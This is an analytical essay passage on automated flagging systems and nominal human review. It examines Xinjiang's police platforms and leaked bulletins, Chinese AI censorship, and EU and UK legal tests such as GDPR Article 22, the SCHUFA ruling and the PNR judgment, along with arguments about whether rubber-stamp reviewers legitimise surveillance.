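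Many of the platform's triggers were ordinary behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, staying abroad "too long" or driving a car registered to someone else. People were also flagged because a relative had a new phone number. If 100,000 people changed numbers in a year and each had five relatives on file, that rule could flag up to 500,000 people. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of person for special attention, including unofficial imams and people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission.

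Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules of the form "if this, then investigate", despite official claims of sophistication. An alert about an unusual meter reading, for example, can be accurate without being evidence of danger.

The official received the alert as an "investigative mission" with a form to fill in.

| What the platform noticed | What the official had to find out | Some of the answers on the form |
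|---|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | The reason | New appliances, renovation, farming, no explanation |
| An identity card that had gone "off-grid" | The reason | Work elsewhere, hospital, criminal detention, political education |
| A second-hand car, or one on a watch list | Who was driving it, and whether their phone held suspicious software | Borrowed, used for business, sale not yet registered |

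"Political education" refers to camps that, by credible estimates, held up to a million people. The platform could therefore send an official to look for someone the police had already detained.

The official also recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. The app allowed an official to accept an innocent explanation.

### What an official risked by clearing someone

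The app logged officials' locations when they submitted information. A page titled "my score" rated their progress on their tasks, and another let supervisors monitor that progress. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the score worked, so it is unclear whether clearing a person raised an official's score as much as reporting one.

Officials in Xinjiang had a stronger reason to protect themselves than Israeli officers, who were under pressure to meet arrest targets. The crackdown also detained officials whom the authorities thought disloyal, and those from ethnic minorities were at particular risk. Reporting someone could therefore be the safer choice for an official, even if the flag was almost certainly wrong.

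Former residents described checks in which a reasonable explanation didn't help. Police found WhatsApp on the phone of a man who regularly travelled back to Xinjiang from abroad. He told them that new phones in the country where he lived came with it installed. They asked for a receipt, and his wife sent one, but the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

In another case, an official phoned a woman to ask how long she had had her number. She said 11 years, and he accused her of lying because his records showed seven. Frightened, she accidentally cut off the call and then got a new SIM card using her son's identity card, which looked more suspicious than the original discrepancy. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son.

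Release from detention did not necessarily cancel a flag. A man who had spent several weeks in a police detention centre set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after he got out. The police told him they updated the list every day and advised him to stay away from public places.

### The week of 24,412 flags

The China Cables, leaked Communist Party documents that news organisations published in 2019, include bulletins about people the platform had picked out by a single criterion. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) is about 4,122 people who had opened and closed accounts with the same identity card at least three times. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) is about 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

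*Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports what officials did with the automated alerts in four southern prefectures from June 19 to 25, 2017.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Criminally detained | "Temporarily unable to be detained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | None listed | 4,156 |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 237 |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 825 |
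| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 290 |
| Total given | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 5,508 |

The prefectures' flags actually add up to 24,612. The English translation lists Kashgar twice, and the 825 it gives for Kashgar in the last column almost certainly belongs to Kizilsu.

Officials sent about 67% of the flagged people to education or criminal detention and put another 2,096 under "preventative surveillance". The bulletin doesn't account for 419 people, or 1.7% of its total, and doesn't report that officials cleared anyone. In Kashgar, the people sent to education, put under surveillance or "temporarily unable to be detained" add up to the number flagged.

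The Irish Times' *The surveillance system behind the repression* concludes that the authorities thought almost everyone the system identified deserved detention or internment. That conclusion depends on how one counts the 5,508 people whom officials were "temporarily unable" to detain. Officials reported problems such as people who had moved away, people they couldn't identify and people who had died while others went on using their documents. If officials would have detained all 5,508 had they found them, the share of identified people they detained or would have detained rises to about 90%.

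The catch rate depends on how many of the flags were right. If 1% of the flagged people were planning violence, 24,168 were not. In that case, the catch rate would be at most 33% if officials rejected the flag on everyone they did not detain or send to education, and under 2% if they rejected only the flags on the 419 missing people. The party's rule did not require a plan for violence, so by that rule many more of the flags were correct.

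The results also varied by place. Officials detained or sent to education 92% of the people flagged in Hotan but only 32% in Kizilsu. The people flagged may have differed between the two places, or Hotan's officials may have been stricter or had more room in their camps.

The bulletin's instructions made it hard for officials to clear anyone. Officials had to choose among detention, education, interrogation and "prevention and control" according to the tags the platform had attached to a person. The instructions described people who were hard to check as "risks within risks", so a failed check counted against the person. A public official with no problem still had to sort things out with their employer and write a guarantee. In a handwritten note, Zhu Hailun, a senior regional official, told local leaders to "increase the intensity of examinations".

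*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) adds that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow the platform without question. An officer under such an order has no authority to reject a flag, even with ample time to check it.

The bulletin covers one week in four prefectures and does not record how long officials spent on each person or whether they met that person. An interviewee in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) describes the platform in the present tense. This suggests that the platform is still running, but it is not new evidence about how police handle its alerts.

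### Religious recordings on a list of banned files

Police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, also searched phones for banned files. They forced residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which compared the hashes of files on the phone with those on a police list, much as Meta's software compares new uploads with its banks. Human Rights Watch's *Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analyses a leaked police database that contains a master list of about 50,000 files police considered "violent and terrorist" and what appear to be the app's search results.

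Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app ran nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones. It found a match on about 1,400 of them, or one phone in 860.

A match of this kind almost always identifies the file correctly, so whether it indicates extremist content depends on what the police put on the list. The list included beheading videos, but also Quran readings, wedding songs, a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and two episodes of a Chinese travel show that referred to the war in Syria. The police included the Quran readings because they counted them as extremist, whereas the Colombian cartoon was in Meta's bank by mistake.

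| Type of material | Share of the roughly 1,000 matched files | Share of the 1,400 flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Could not be identified | 28% | 48% |

Quoting only half of the first row can be misleading. Religious recordings made up most of the unique files but appeared on only about 170 phones, perhaps because someone who keeps the whole Quran has a separate file for each of its 114 chapters. Files calling for violence appeared on about 56 phones. Other phones may also have had such files, since Human Rights Watch couldn't identify the files on some of them, but a person can own a gruesome video without intending to hurt anyone.

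A second reviewer would not have helped the people who had the Quran readings, or a visa applicant who had posted "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine".

The database does not show what happened to the 1,400 owners, but the consequences could be serious. Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Authorities were holding about a tenth of them because they or a relative had downloaded or shared such files. A former detainee recalled a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, which she passed to a friend. He received six years in prison and his daughter received three.

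### The government's case

Chinese authorities argue that Xinjiang needs aggressive surveillance to fight separatism, terrorism and extremism. They blame terrorists, some with foreign links, for attacks including the 2014 bombing of an Urumqi market. In a March 2019 White Paper, the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. It also claims that its systems target terrorists "with precision".

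Preventing an attack sometimes requires noticing things that are legal. For example, an investigator looking for a bomb-maker might want to know about cutting tools with no reasonable domestic use, which were also an option on the electricity form. But in one week, officials in four prefectures sent more people to "education" than the total number of terrorists the government's White Paper said had been arrested across Xinjiang in about five years. Either most of those people were not terrorists by the government's own count, or the White Paper left them out.

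Human Rights Watch also found that many of the behaviours that set off alerts are not crimes under Chinese law, and that the police have no general power to search phones outside a criminal investigation. The app's developer and its parent company did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions before the report was published.

### Language models that flag text

The 2017 platform relied heavily on simple rules about behaviour. Language models can instead analyse what people write, and Chinese companies now sell them for censorship. Ryan and colleagues, who work with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and had funding from the Human Rights Foundation, describe a system in which software flags or deletes most of the material and people judge satire, coded speech and other doubtful cases. The search company Baidu sells a platform that sorts flagged items into high-risk and standard queues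 for reviewers. Baidu claims that the platform logs every decision and that reviewers re-check a sample.

Those are a seller's claims about its product, but job advertisements support the claims about human reviewers. In 100 advertisements from 2025, companies looked for reviewers with qualities such as "political acumen", most often offering 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). The companies often expected reviewers to help improve the software, for example by reporting its mistakes. The advertisements don't show how much time reviewers get or how many flags they reject.

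A leaked dataset is evidence of automated flagging. *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that it contains 133,000 items, with prompts telling a language model how to classify and rank sensitive content. TechCrunch reports that the dataset's label, "public opinion work", usually refers to censorship and propaganda, but the files don't identify who made it. The dataset therefore doesn't show which agency used it, if any did, or whether a person confirmed the results.

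The evidence about the police is weaker. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for tasks such as predicting risks, dispatching officers and analysing data. One of the more detailed announcements, from Weiyuan County in Gansu province, described tracking suspects and vehicles. None of the announcements that Ryan and colleagues describe involves an officer confirming a flag on a message.

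Much of the technology for Uyghur and Tibetan still seems to be in development. Commercial models handle these languages badly, so the state is paying for better ones. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory in Beijing that works on models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and the government has begun testing some systems for monitoring opinion in minority languages. Meanwhile, companies advertise for reviewers who can read Uyghur and Tibetan.

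Prosecutors in Shanghai have a clearer procedure for disagreeing with a model, though it covers criminal cases, not messages. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or who wants probation when it recommends prison, must explain why and send an approval form to a superior. The published description includes no form for a prosecutor who agrees with the model, so disagreeing takes more work, as it did for the people who had to type in a correction in the emissions experiment.

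OpenAI has found some Chinese users trying to build monitoring tools with ChatGPT. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* describes plans for a "probe" to find extremist, ethnic, religious or political posts, allegedly for a government client. OpenAI said its own models did not do the monitoring. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes the activity it found as consistent with individual users, not large-scale adoption by institutions. In 2026, OpenAI was still banning accounts that wanted help designing such systems, according to its *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign*.

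The user with the closest known link to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The reports described an effort to silence critics around the world that involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. They suggest that Chinese police use language models, but in this case to suppress critics rather than to decide whether a flagged message is a threat.

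## When human review is only a formality: legal tests and the argument about legitimacy

Police in Xinjiang who had orders to follow the platform without question could not reject a flag, so their review was nominal. Most cases are harder to classify, because the reviewer can reject a flag but often lacks the time or information to judge whether it is wrong. European courts and regulators use different tests for how much a person must do before a decision stops counting as automated.

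Suppose a private college in the Netherlands pays a company to scan students' chats. A student writes, "I'll kill him if he eats my lunch again," and the software labels the message "threat of violence, 94%". A contractor for the company sees the label, the score and that one sentence, and confirms the flag after 12 seconds. The college suspends the student for two weeks that afternoon, as it nearly always does when the company reports a threat. Nobody reads the rest of the chat or talks to the student.

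### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A two-week suspension is probably significant enough. The argument would be about the word "solely", because the college could say that the contractor was also involved in the decision.

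The EU's national data protection regulators anticipated this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018). The campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed their warning that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives the example of an employee who rubber-stamps automatically generated profiles. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* explains that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

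The contractor, whose training was a slideshow and a quiz, has the authority to reject the flag but may not be competent to judge threats. The contractor also saw only one sentence, so did not assess all the relevant data, and the student had no chance to add anything. The suspension would therefore probably count as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

The guidelines set no minimum time for review. Article 22 concerns decisions that significantly affect people, so a contractor can dismiss a flagged picture of a sunset in two seconds without breaching it. The article also doesn't help the victim of a real threat that a reviewer dismissed just as quickly.

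Even if the suspension counts as automated, it may be legal. Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the college relied on a contract or consent, it would at least have to let the student ask for a person to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for data on health, religion or political opinions, which flagged messages often reveal.

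### When the score is the decision

A company that scores people can argue that it decides nothing, because its customers make the final choice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took this position after a lender refused a woman a loan and she asked SCHUFA about her score. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

Her case reached the EU's highest court, the CJEU, as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred it had noticed a gap in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

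The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that they noted a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their concern that companies could circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as a preparatory step.

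The college's position is like the lender's, since it suspends nearly every student the company reports and couldn't explain why the software gave the lunch message 94%. If the contractor's click is a token gesture, the company has in effect made an automated decision, and the student could demand an explanation from the company too. But the ruling was about credit scores, and a court might not extend it to school discipline.

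The SCHUFA test concerns how much the outcome depends on the score, while the regulators' guidelines concern what the reviewer did, so the two can give different results. Suppose 97% of the software's flags are correct, and a reviewer reads each chat for ten minutes and confirms exactly those. The review is excellent, but a court could still find that the outcome depends strongly on the score. A contractor who spends 12 seconds on each flag and dismisses all but a random 1% would probably pass the SCHUFA test, because few high scores would lead to a suspension.

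### Uber's and Ola's drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed them. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and there was no sign that they had talked to the drivers. In the Ola case, the court applied Article 22 to the fraud scores the company gave its drivers.

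By this standard, the college couldn't rely on a note that an analyst had reviewed the message. It would have to show what the contractor knew about threats and what they had looked at, and a log of a 12-second review would probably count against the college.

### Airline passengers and written criteria

EU law is more demanding about airline passengers. Under a directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold, police units use software to check travellers' details for links to terrorism and serious crime. A person must individually review every match, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. Five out of six people the software picks out are wrongly identified, according to a European Commission assessment cited in EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*.

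The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-817/19* (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges said that the system's appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check, and that governments must lay down clear and precise rules for it. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* adds that reviewers need objective criteria for verifying a match, and that passengers must learn enough to decide whether to go to court. The judges also ruled out self-learning AI that can change its own assessment process without human review. If nobody can tell why the software picked someone, it is hard for the reviewer to check the match or for the passenger to challenge it.

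The directive doesn't cover colleges, but it is a useful model of what a real check involves. The contractor in the example had no written criteria for telling a joke from a threat, and the student received no reasons to dispute. A police unit normally has 24 hours to validate a match, but that deadline doesn't show how long anyone spends on it. At the Commission's error rate, 500 out of 600 matches would be wrong. Hurried reviewers who caught half of those errors would still forward 250 innocent travellers along with the 100 correct matches.

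### The AI Act and the UK's 2025 law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. The Act also requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The contractor's screen, with one sentence and an unexplained 94%, would make this oversight difficult. But the Act requires only that reviewers be able to disagree and sets no minimum rate for catching errors, so a company might try to comply with a training module and a reject button.

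The Act's high-risk rules probably do not cover the college's software. The list of high-risk uses includes monitoring students for forbidden behaviour during tests and assessing whether a migrant is a security risk, but not scanning students' chats. The duties have also not taken effect, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

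If the college were in Leeds, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would apply. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The 12-second review would probably not count as meaningful involvement, but this would matter less than in the Netherlands, because British organisations may now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell the person, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. The college could therefore suspend the student over the lunch message without a human reviewer, provided that the student could ask for one afterwards.

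### Police and security services

These protections are weaker where a wrong flag can do the most harm. The GDPR does not cover police work to prevent or investigate crime. The passenger ruling, summarised in FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19*, applied the GDPR to the airlines' handling of the data but not to the police units' analysis. A separate EU directive binds the police and bans harmful decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. A national parliament could therefore let the police act on the lunch message after a 12-second review, or without any review, if the student could ask for a person to look at the case later.

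National security is outside EU law, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a Dutch intelligence service flagged the message, none of the tests above would apply, although national law and the European Convention on Human Rights would. The Act also normally requires two people to confirm a match from high-risk software that identifies people at a distance, such as live facial recognition, but lawmakers who consider this disproportionate can waive it for police and immigration authorities.

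None of these laws binds Gaggle in Kansas, ICE in Vermont or the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's targets.

### Accepting is easier than rejecting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Its training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and applications from EU citizens to stay in the UK. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

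An official who spent a minute on each recommendation could accept 480 in an eight-hour day. If typing an explanation for each rejection took another 22 seconds, the official could reject only about 350. The true difference is probably larger, because the official also has to think of a reason that a manager will accept.

The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff could accept or reject each recommendation and that it set no targets for either. But officials with a backlog still have an incentive to accept, because it saves time. The department also said that IPIC was "not an automated decision-making tool" and involved no training or profiling. IPIC uses business rules, which select records that meet certain conditions. However, the GDPR defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as behaviour, health or movements, and Privacy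 International found that IPIC processes health data and data from GPS tags. It is debatable whether the rules evaluate people or only sort their files.

It is reasonable to ask officials why they reject a recommendation, because their answers could help the department find bad rules. But if a migrant faces enforcement action, the official will have accepted the recommendation, so the file may contain no reasons. In its complaint to the regulator, Privacy International quoted lawyers who said that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons, and that the Home Office was using the tool in decisions about people in detention.

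Another Home Office system left staff unable to act on mistakes they had noticed. In October 2024, the department replaced its border watch-list software with Helios. Under the old system, a team had corrected errors in real time, but Helios users could not amend records themselves. They had no dedicated way to report errors, and the department told them to leave personal information out of their reports, so the incorrect record was almost impossible to identify. The regulator, the ICO, found in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* that wrong information had led officers to detain people for extra checks. Even after an officer correctly decided that a traveller was not a threat, the same record could cause the traveller to be stopped again on the next trip.

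### How nominal review could legitimise surveillance

Some critics think nominal review makes matters worse because it helps institutions justify surveillance they could not otherwise defend.

1. Legal limits on automated decisions mostly fall away once a person is involved.
2. Many reviewers lack the time, information or authority to catch mistakes.
3. When a mistake does harm, the institution can blame the reviewer.
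4. Judges and the public accept surveillance more readily if they believe that a person checks the results.

If all four are true, an institution can gain legal cover, someone to blame and public trust by adding a reviewer who changes almost nothing.

Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) describes "quasi-automation", in which people are formally part of a decision but mostly rubber-stamp it. His examples include content moderation and police checks on air passengers. He judges whether someone has real influence by factors such as their time, qualifications, access to information and authority.

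The Working Party and the Amsterdam court have closed part of the loophole by refusing to count symbolic human involvement, but someone still has to notice that the involvement was symbolic. The suspended student would hear only that an analyst had reviewed the message, and would need to take the college to court or persuade a regulator to look at the logs. Institutions can therefore benefit from a nominal reviewer even when the law doesn't count the review.

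M. C. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly protects the system by absorbing blame. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

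This fits message review less well. Meta did blame "human review error" for removing the abortion posts, but it named no moderator, and US regulators mostly fined brokers rather than the staff who had closed alerts. Blame has more often passed between organisations. SCHUFA pointed to its customers, Gaggle's founder pointed to the school in Tennessee, and the State Department relied on Homeland Security's conclusions. A person who wants a correction may then find no one who accepts responsibility for the decision.

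Governments use human review to reassure people. The Home Office's privacy assessment for live facial recognition promises that "the technology does not make enforcement decisions" and that staff will review every alert, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office publishes LFR privacy assessment for immigration enforcement*. This may be a better check than most, because staff must also carry out a second identity check, which gives them evidence the software didn't have. It is less clear how much such promises persuade people. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that the judges in the passenger ruling had accepted an error-prone system because of the manual review. It argued that the system was clearly unsuitable because five in six matches were false.

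The judges relied on the manual review but didn't treat it as sufficient. They also cut the general storage period from five years to six months and barred countries from applying the system to flights within the EU unless they faced a genuine terrorist threat.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the fullest statement of the argument about legitimacy. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require, so the policies legitimise flawed software and give a false sense of security. He would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show that the proposed oversight works.

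### Would the software run without a reviewer?

Defenders of human review can point to reviewers who catch errors even in poor conditions. When users appealed 215 wrong removals of the Colombian cartoon, Meta's moderators reversed 210 of them. Gaggle's contractors seem to have rejected at least 98% of wrong flags. By March 2026, after the Home Office gave border staff a way to report errors in Helios, they had raised more than 6,500 incidents and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

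Removing the reviewer could also be worse than keeping a bad one, if the institution would then act on every flag. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1,000 people and a hurried reviewer rejects 10% of those flags, so 900 people suffer the consequences. Without the reviewer, all 1,000 would suffer them if the institution kept using the software, and none would if it stopped.

More generally, let c be the catch rate and q the probability that the institution would use the software without review. The expected number of people harmed is 1,000 × (1 − c) with the reviewer and 1,000 × q without, so the reviewer reduces the harm only if q is greater than 1 − c. That means q must be above 90% if the catch rate is 10%, but only above 2% if the catch rate is 98%. The calculation leaves out the real threats that the software finds, which are a reason to keep using the software.

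Much of the disagreement comes down to what institutions would do without a reviewer. Social media platforms would probably act on flags anyway, since TikTok already makes most removals without human review. Democracies would probably be much less likely to arrest or deport people automatically, because an openly automatic system would meet strong legal and public opposition. Nominal review is therefore most likely to legitimise surveillance where mistakes deprive people of their liberty.

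A named reviewer can also testify, which software can't. In AAUP v. Rubio, officials had to answer questions under oath, and the judge learned from their answers how little each office had checked. The students whose visas were at stake would have learned much less from a list of scores. But this safeguard works only if there is a lawsuit, the file names the reviewer, and the reviewer remembers the case. An IPIC official who gave no reasons for accepting a recommendation may be unable to explain the decision a year later.

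The strongest objection to Green's proposal is that proof takes time, and a school might miss a suicide note while it waits. But the test itself could be short, since at 12 seconds each the contractor would review a hundred planted wrong flags in 20 minutes. The college could run the test before it suspended anyone, and in the meantime a counsellor could still talk to students about their messages.
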